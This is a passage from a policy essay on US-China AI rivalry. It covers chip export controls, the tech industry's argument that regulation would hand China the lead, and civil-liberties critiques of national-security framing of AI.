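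In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, but on November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

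Washington has since moved back towards restricting chip exports. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' datacentres. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In early December, Congress was preparing to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

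### How much time a lead in chips buys

Suppose the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year and its rival always has a quarter as much. If nothing else changes, the rival will reach the leader's present level in exactly a year.

But algorithms improve too. "Effective compute" is the chips' raw output multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, and both sides get every improvement at once, then effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. The rival still has to make up a factor of four, but at this speed it does so sooner. If L is the lag in years:

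24^L = 4, so L = ln 4 / ln 24 ≈ 0.44 years, or about 5 months.

Other assumptions give other lags:

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | When the rival gets the improvements | Rival's lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | None | – | 12 months |
| A quarter | Fourfold (Amodei's guess in January 2025) | At once | 6 months |
| A quarter | Sixfold | At once | 5 months |
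| An eighth | Sixfold | At once | 8 months |
| A quarter | Sixfold | Six months late | 9 months |

Halving the rival's chips extends the lead by less than three months. Keeping new algorithms secret for six months extends it by slightly more, so supporters of chip controls have reason to worry about spies as much as Aschenbrenner does.

The example assumes that effective compute alone determines how good a model is, that both sides put the same share of their chips into training, and that the ratio between them stays fixed. None of this is quite true. AI companies use many of their chips for experiments, so a country with fewer chips may also discover fewer algorithms. A rival could partly make up for a shortage by concentrating its chips in one project. And if the controls slowed the growth of its chip supply, the lag would lengthen every year, as Amodei expected.

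Faster algorithmic progress also affects the two purposes of a lead differently. At any given moment, the leader still has four times as much effective compute as its rival, which matters for military purposes. But the rival reaches the leader's current level after five months, so safety researchers who need a year to understand a dangerous system get less than half the time they need.

### What the controls have done so far

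Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Amodei had argued that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smugglers could hide a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide one worth $10 billion. The median estimate is higher than the tens of thousands he mentioned but far below the millions he worried about.

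Megaspeed is a more awkward case for him. Johnson reported that the company made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips and that some of the chips may have gone to China, though it isn't clear how many. Chinese companies also may not need to smuggle chips if they can rent them in Southeast Asia, which is why the November rule covers datacentres there.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American companies were buying millions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Their market share is weak evidence of a recovery, since Chinese chips could dominate even a small market simply because few others were available.

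Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to less computation in training. When Beijing prepared to let some companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips in July 2026, analysts said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*).

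It is harder to show that the controls caused China's lag. Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These figures fit the arithmetic above, but differences in money, data or experience could also explain them. By Amodei's own account, DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies in early 2025. If so, the controls explain little of its lag at that point, and his case for them depended on their effect on later models.

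### Rivalry, Chinese chips and racing at home

Critics say that the controls turn a commercial competition into a hostile one. When Congress took up the chip bills in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the whole entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, because nobody yet knows how to control the systems that the winner would build.

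Supporters can reply that China wanted its own advanced chips well before 2022. The controls also have not prevented negotiation. Trump announced the H200 sales after meeting Xi, so the restrictions may have given him something to offer. But if a president trades the controls away for other concessions, the US loses the lead that safety advocates wanted from them.

The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers, since customers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong complicate this argument, because the United States had approved H200 sales and Beijing still held most of the chips back to reduce its dependence on American technology.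 Four years of controls may have prompted that policy, but selling the chips again did not reverse it.

How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If Amodei is right that the decisive period is now, a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 matters less than a lead today. If powerful AI is ten years away, the controls could lose their effect before it arrives and leave China with its own supply of chips, which American licences would not cover.

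For people mainly concerned with safety, the most damaging objection is that American companies will use the extra time to race one another, much as the leaders of Aschenbrenner's Project might choose to extend their lead. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei himself writes that AI systems might turn a lead into a lasting advantage by helping to build better systems, while in *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes democracies using it to proceed more cautiously.

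Supporters answer that no American government will slow its companies down while China is close behind, so a lead is necessary even if it isn't enough. The rest of Amodei's plan requires binding rules for American companies. While testing remains voluntary, a company that used the lead for safety work would risk losing ground to domestic competitors.

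## The technology companies' case: regulation would hand the lead to China

Many technology companies argue that binding rules of the kind Amodei's plan needs would make the United States lose its lead over China. They reason that Congress can restrain Google and Meta but not Alibaba or Huawei, so the rules would burden only American companies.

The companies argue first that size and speed decide which country leads in technology. A frontier model needs datacentres that cost billions of dollars, which few companies can afford. A company that releases a good model early wins customers who find it inconvenient to switch, and it can spend their payments on the next model. A court that broke up the company would divide its money and engineers, and a regulator that delayed its models for months would give competitors time to catch up.

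The second step is that technological leadership decides national security, because the best AI will help a country's spies, hackers and military planners. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress in 2026 that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will "likely win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. If so, a rule must prevent a lot of harm at home to justify a delay of even a few months.

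This is an unusual use of security language, because the exceptional measure the companies ask for is an exemption from regulation, which would have the state do less.

### The argument against antitrust

Facebook's leaders used the argument against antitrust law well before ChatGPT existed. In April 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a data leak, a news photographer captured his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) reports that he planned to answer any question about breaking up the company with "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". At the hearing, he called Chinese internet companies a strategic and competitive threat, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*.

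Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same point on television in May 2019, a week after one of the company's founders called for its breakup. She said Americans also worried about the power of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up", Firstpost (2019) reported. She added that she had heard this worry in private meetings with both parties in Washington, according to the CNBC transcript.

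Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and whose members included senior executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. The Commission warned in its final report that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the Commission's recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*.

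The Commission mostly wanted the government to do more, including spending more on research. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt and other leaders of the Commission founded afterwards, came closer to arguing for deregulation. According to EPIC's *Playing Both Sides*, it published a blog post that attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

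In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved several antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology platforms. Three months later, twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta and former director of national intelligence Dan Coats, asked congressional leaders to study the effects on national security before going further. They objected that the bills would restrict American companies but not Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba, according to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). A few days earlier, Coats had argued more specifically that big American technology companies are able to help the government against foreign hackers partly because of their size, according to Competition Policy International's *New study says antitrust bills put US security at risk*.

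Several of the twelve had worked for, or joined the boards of, organizations that took money from companies such as Google and Amazon. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported Politico's finding that all twelve had notable financial ties to big technology companies, either directly or through such organizations.

David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, replied that competition drives innovation and that the lack of it was itself a danger to security. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other advocacy groups added that relying on a few giant companies gives foreign spies very attractive targets. They also doubted that the United States could beat China at building national champions, since China can give its companies more than a billion customers. They claimed TikTok would not exist if Facebook hadn't killed Vine, an American video app, but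 Twitter owned Vine and chose to close it. Former security officials also supported the bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google*. None of the bills to break up the platforms or limit how they treat competitors became law.

There is now some evidence from AI for each side. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies that overtook most of the giants the letter defended. But they did it with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which might have had less to invest if they had been broken up.

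### The 2025 submissions and the fight over state laws

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan, and the companies answered in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes their submissions. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal rule that would override state laws (preemption) and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Amazon wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" served national security best.

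OpenAI also applied the argument to copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers could train on anything while American ones had no right to use copyrighted works, the race was effectively over. Access to data affects how good a model is, but a company that would otherwise have to pay authors has a commercial reason to call copyright a national-security matter.

Anthropic also cited the rivalry with China, but it asked for more government involvement. It wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly, though it also warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy at home.

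Complying with fifty different state laws is expensive, which is a reasonable argument for federal preemption that does not depend on China, but supporters have invoked China as well. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

A milder version came back in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models, but not those on their use, for three years. It would also make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carson, whose group had welcomed Trump's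 June order, called the preemption a "generational mistake", because states could no longer go further than Congress. By September Congress had not acted, and some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

The companies have also funded opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

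### From 90 days to 30

The argument had its clearest success in May 2026, when Trump shelved the earlier draft of the June order. That draft included a voluntary review of up to 90 days before a model's release. He postponed the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony, and told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

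Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March, spoke to Trump in the hours before the decision. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited them with persuading the White House, though PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks feared voluntary review would work like a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was Trump's dislike of regulation, and called the order "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Concern about China may therefore have been only part of the reason for the delay.

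Trump signed the order on June 2 with a 30-day window. The rest of the text hardly changed, as LaCasse noted in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* and Lennett noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

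Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. With that gap, if the government took the full 90 days to review every American model, each would reach the public three months late, and the public lead would shrink to four months. It would shrink only once, because the next model would also be three months late, not six. A 30-day review would leave a lead of six months, or all seven if it ran alongside the company's own final tests.

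These figures describe products on sale. During a review, a company can still use the model internally and train the next one, so its technical lead should change little. The main loss is three months of revenue, which could otherwise pay for chips. Security agencies would also see the model before any foreign customer. Sacks's fear of compulsory licensing was a more serious objection than the concern about delay, since a regulator that could refuse a model might hold it back indefinitely.

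The industry was also divided over the order. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the voluntary review. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

In October Trump announced another voluntary arrangement, an accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

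### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the companies' position the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. Abiri sets aside whether the arms-race metaphor is apt and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer in such a race. That requires three assumptions, and Abiri disputes all of them:

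- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Oversight slows companies down enough to matter.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes the first point with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But rivals catch up because algorithms keep getting cheaper to run, researchers change jobs, and many companies publish their model weights.

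The Arena figures probably understate the gap, since people chatting with two models may not notice which is better at hard problems. The companies can also argue that if a lead lasts only seven months, they can't spare three of them. Abiri accepts that even a short lead would be valuable if it brought a decisive advantage, so the companies' case depends heavily on the third assumption.

On the second, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed companies up. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and fixed timetables. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. These cases show that companies move faster under good regulation than under bad, but the technology companies are comparing regulation with none. The evidence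 about AI itself is thin, and one survey that Abiri cites as part of it asked investors about digital assets. Abiri also concedes that some rules do great harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

The third assumption matters most to Abiri's case. In the near term, deregulation removes liability rules and requirements to label AI-generated content, which makes cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda easier. A few years on, there might be no tests of whether models help people make biological weapons, and no screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the long run, a government that has dismantled its oversight can't stop companies from skimping on safety in a race to AGI. Rivals soon acquire the same abilities, so a country that drops safeguards to move faster loses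 its advantage quickly but is left with the danger. Its deregulation also encourages other countries to deregulate.

This argument is persuasive about attackers who use American models, since American rules can make those models safer, but less persuasive about those who use foreign ones. If Chinese developers release equally capable open-weight models seven months later, American testing protects people for about seven months. The rapid spread of AI capabilities therefore weakens the case for some safeguards as well as the companies' case for speed. DNA screening doesn't have this problem, because the companies that make the DNA can check an order no matter which model helped to write it.

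### Does China regulate AI less?

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the public must register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. The United States has no comparable federal requirement.

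Chinese officials have eased the burden, partly to help their own companies compete. They dropped blanket licensing from the draft rules, as well as a requirement that output be truthful, which no chatbot could have met. By March 2025, 346 services had registered, and most leading models were completing the process within weeks. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Much of the burden also comes from political censorship, which an American safety law would not copy. Even so, it is false that only American companies would face rules before release.

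The companies' case was less accurate on antitrust. Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Trump, said China "has no antitrust laws", according to Fox Business' *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable*. China has had an antitrust law since 2008. Two years after Sandberg said nobody would break up Chinese companies, Chinese regulators wanted to break up Alipay, the payments app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. They had already stopped Ant's record share sale. Axios pointed out that the twelve former officials left this crackdown out of their letter. The crackdown may have slowed Chinese companies, but Alibaba still built some of the world's leading open-weight models afterward.

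### Have American rules slowed anyone down?

Evidence that a particular AI rule has held back a leading American company is hard to find, partly because there have been few rules. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American AI companies. The order was in force for most of the period in which the gap between American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena narrowed, which fits his claim. But the order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results, and Chinese companies were catching up under stricter rules of their own.

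The clearest American restrictions on leading AI models have come from security officials. In spring 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, Kahn reported. In June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026). Neither decision was based on a safety law with published standards, so companies that dislike unpredictable delays have some reason to want clear rules.

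Opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning, since it has more digital regulation and fewer large technology companies than the United States. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri also draws on, attributes Europe's lag mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford agrees that regulation imposes compliance costs, particularly on small companies. Lawmakers can limit that problem by exempting small companies. The June 2026 draft bill, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

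### Business in China

Many of the companies that warn about China have also done business there. The American Economic Liberties Project listed examples in its 2021 letter. Google worked on a censored search engine for China and dropped it after employees and human rights groups protested. Apple makes most of its products there, and Facebook, which China blocks, had earned more than $5 billion from Chinese advertisers. Nvidia, as the dispute over the H200 showed, has lobbied to sell China the chips that Amodei wants to withhold.

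Schmidt drew particular criticism. In 2019, while he chaired the Commission and warned about China's use of AI, his private foundation made a $17 million investment with links to China's AI industry, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. He also invested in American AI start-ups during his tenure. CNBC found no sign that he broke any law or ethics rule, according to Slashdot's summary of its reporting, *Google's Eric Schmidt helped write AI laws without disclosing investments*.

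None of this makes the argument wrong. A person can profit from China and still be right about the danger it poses, and the former officials who signed the 2021 letter may have believed what it said. But their ties are a reason to want evidence that does not come from the companies, and there is little such evidence on the cost of AI rules.

The companies' dealings in China are relevant to one premise of their case, that a lead for American companies is a lead for the United States. Companies answer to shareholders, and if the law allows it, they may sell their best technology to the rival they warn about. Some of the people who most want to beat China therefore support export controls, which are a form of regulation.

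## The civil-liberties and AI ethics case against security framing

Civil-liberties groups and AI ethics scholars object to security language both when companies invoke China to fend off regulation and when people worried about catastrophe use it to bring in the NSA or the Pentagon. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, complains that "arms-race logic" makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. Two of its scholars argue that the same logic is lowering the standards for military AI. Other critics worry more about surveillance, or about decisions that nobody outside the government can check.

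### Cheaper surveillance

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his executive order, Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. His main point was that surveillance has become cheaper. Before smartphones, following one person took a lot of work, and nobody could go back and find out where that person had been the year before. These limits gave Americans much of their protection from surveillance. Phones now record where people go, and data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, sell the records. Analyzing so many records used to be expensive, but AI can do it cheaply.

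In Guariglia's example, a language model could infer that somebody belongs to a mosque because the person often visits its website, responds to its social media posts and carries a phone that is near the building during services. Records that are trivial individually can together reveal a person's religion, and the government needs no prior evidence of a crime to combine them.

Intelligence agencies already hold or can buy such records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and they also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Many rules that bind other agencies do not apply to intelligence agencies. When the Biden administration set civil-rights and safety rules for federal agencies' use of AI in March 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union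 (ACLU) praised their broad scope but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut them. Looser rules may therefore apply to an AI system if the government moves it from a civilian office to an intelligence agency.

Guariglia also worries about AI mistakes. When a Massachusetts lawyer filed papers citing cases that AI had invented, the court could look up the cases and punish the lawyer. An analyst who accepts a link that AI has invented between a citizen and a terrorist group is much less likely to hear about the error, because the citizen never sees the file.

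The mosque example is hypothetical, but Guariglia also pointed to actual practice in China, where the government combines camera footage, facial recognition and social-media monitoring to find dissidents, and in American police forces, whose "real-time crime centers" sometimes merge hundreds of sources. Evidence about American intelligence agencies is thinner, partly because they publish little. Faiza Patel (2023) told senators that the Brennan Center, after a decade of work on the subject, had found little public evidence that many security AI tools were effective, but considerable evidence of risks to privacy and civil rights.

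AI safety advocates are responsible for little of this. The NSA has been one of the biggest adopters of AI for years, as Rather and Toomey of the ACLU point out. It would probably have kept adopting AI even if nobody had warned of extinction. Treating AI risk as a security matter may make the problem worse by giving the agency early access to the best models and an argument against new limits. Congress could still reduce the danger by enacting the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024, but Guariglia was still asking Congress to enact it two years later.

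### Failure rates and military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of using the vocabulary of safety engineering without following its standards. They think this weakens the testing of AI that armies use to choose targets and gather intelligence.

Safety engineers start from a decision about how much harm is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, which matched the risks people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for far fewer. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks, while the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

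Starr also thought that democracies give extra weight to harm that falls heavily on one person. They consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to lose a day each. Autocracies and armies tend to add up the total harm instead. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that Starr was no pacifist and supported President Truman's decision to use the bomb. Even so, he did not conclude that an arms race with the Soviet Union entitled engineers to set the limits themselves.

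Once there is a limit, engineers turn it into a tolerable failure rate for each protective function. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". A function at level 1 may fail at most once in every 10 times it is needed. The maximum falls to once in 100 at level 2, once in 1,000 at level 3 and once in 10,000 at level 4. An emergency valve at level 3, for example, must close at least 999 times out of 1,000.

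It takes many trials to show this by testing alone. If the valve's true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of n successful trials in a row would be 0.999^n. That falls to 5% when n is about 3,000:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

An engineer who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Demonstrating Level 4 would take about 30,000 such trials. The trials count only if they resemble the real use. For a model that translates intercepted phone calls, that means testing it on noisy recordings in the local dialect and comparing its output with reliable translations.

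The engineers also study how the system could fail and what each failure would cause. They put all the evidence into a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular design against set requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are meant to find the most it can do, since one working recipe for a pathogen could be enough to cause harm. Testers might check whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen or break into a network, often while trying to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which AI companies call "red-teaming". An officer who wants to use the same model as a translator needs to know instead how often it makes mistakes.

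Khlaaf and Myers West think that replacing use-specific tests with capability tests lowers the standard for military AI. A model can go through many capability tests without anybody learning how often it fails at the job it will do. High scores on general tasks can then be mistaken for evidence that it is fit for war. Borrowed safety terms can also mislead the officials who approve military systems. An official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets the standards of a nuclear reactor, but Anthropic's version was supposed to show that models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", and it neither defined catastrophe nor gave a number. Officials who believe they are in a race with China also have a reason to accept weak evidence.

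Changing the meaning of "safety" has also made it easier to dismiss. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that traditional safety engineering is meant to ensure reliability.

Khlaaf and Myers West's best American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. They say it tested capabilities instead of building on established military standards. It ended with the creation of an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and little is public about how that office tests models. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operations.

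The gravest example comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. The results could feed into other systems that recommended targets, and each step can add errors. If transcription, translation and target selection were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Another Israeli program estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

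Gaza shows what can happen when an army uses poorly tested AI. But Khlaaf and Myers West give no evidence that Israel used these systems because of capability tests. Task Force Lima fits their argument better, though it doesn't show that a traditional assessment would have rejected any particular system that went into service.

AI safety advocates can reply that governments need both kinds of test. A model that translates Arabic perfectly might still help someone attack a power grid, and no translation test would reveal that. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many of these dangers as speculative, a judgment that later events have undermined. About a year after they wrote, the White House was restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos because of its hacking ability.

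The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, also gives the reply some support. It gave a civilian institute the job of testing models for dangerous abilities, but left each security agency responsible for evaluating the AI it planned to use. Also, not all safety advocates want to speed up military AI. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not allow its models in lethal autonomous weapons.

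### Decisions that outsiders cannot contest

To challenge a government decision, people have to know that officials made it, what standard they applied and what evidence they had. Without published criteria, someone wrongly put on a watchlist can't show a judge that a model misread the data. A journalist can't report that officials broke a rule if the rule is classified. Outside experts can't check a secret test, which is part of Hickok's complaint in Tech Policy Press about the NSA's new benchmark. But publishing the benchmark might show adversaries which attacks the government can detect.

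Courts and private lawsuits already play a smaller role in national security than elsewhere, so the government's own lawyers do much of the oversight, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. These lawyers can ask a human official to explain a decision, but they have a harder time finding out which factors an algorithm weighed or whether it learned from false information.

AI companies keep their training data and methods secret from competitors, and an agency that buys a model can also classify its use of the model. The EFF called the combination a "Frankenstein's Monster" of secrecy and unaccountable power. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU wrote that the group had filed a freedom-of-information request because the public knew next to nothing about the specific AI systems that security agencies used, and even less about any safeguards.

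### Biden's rules and their repeal

NSM-25, which Biden issued on October 24, 2024, was the first comprehensive strategy for governing AI in national-security systems, according to Just Security. The White House's companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules.

The framework banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

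Other uses were "high-impact", such as classifying somebody as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for one of these, an agency had to write down the purpose, the expected benefits and how the system might fail. It then had to test the system in a realistic setting, and abandon it if the tests did not confirm that it worked as intended or if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped to develop the system had to evaluate it for its planned use. Agencies also had to train the system's operators and protect employees who reported misuse.

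Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that the memorandum relied too much on agencies to police themselves (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). The framework's text supports this criticism. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for a year at a time if they would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The public would learn the number of waivers, but not necessarily what they were for. Several bans covered only decisions that rested "solely" on one kind of evidence, so an agency might avoid them by adding evidence of another kind. The framework also set no tolerable failure rates, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider essential.

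On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" and set new rules for AI vendors. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

| Subject | Biden's framework | Trump's memorandum |
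| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Nine named uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Realistic tests for the intended purpose; no use of systems that fall short | Rigorous testing; officials must propose standard methods within 120 days |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, renewable, with published yearly totals | None mentioned |
| Records of sensitive uses | Yearly inventory for the national security adviser | Left to a new policy, due within 90 days |
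| Responsibility | Agency heads, supported by chief AI officers, governance boards and civil-liberties officers | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

The privacy group EPIC objected that the new memorandum tells agencies to respect civil liberties but hardly explains how. EPIC's statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticized a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because these protections also cover many noncitizens.

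Experts disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change", since both presidents wanted human commanders to answer for the use of AI. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply the policy. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, noted that the ban on unlawful surveillance leaves open who decides what is lawful.

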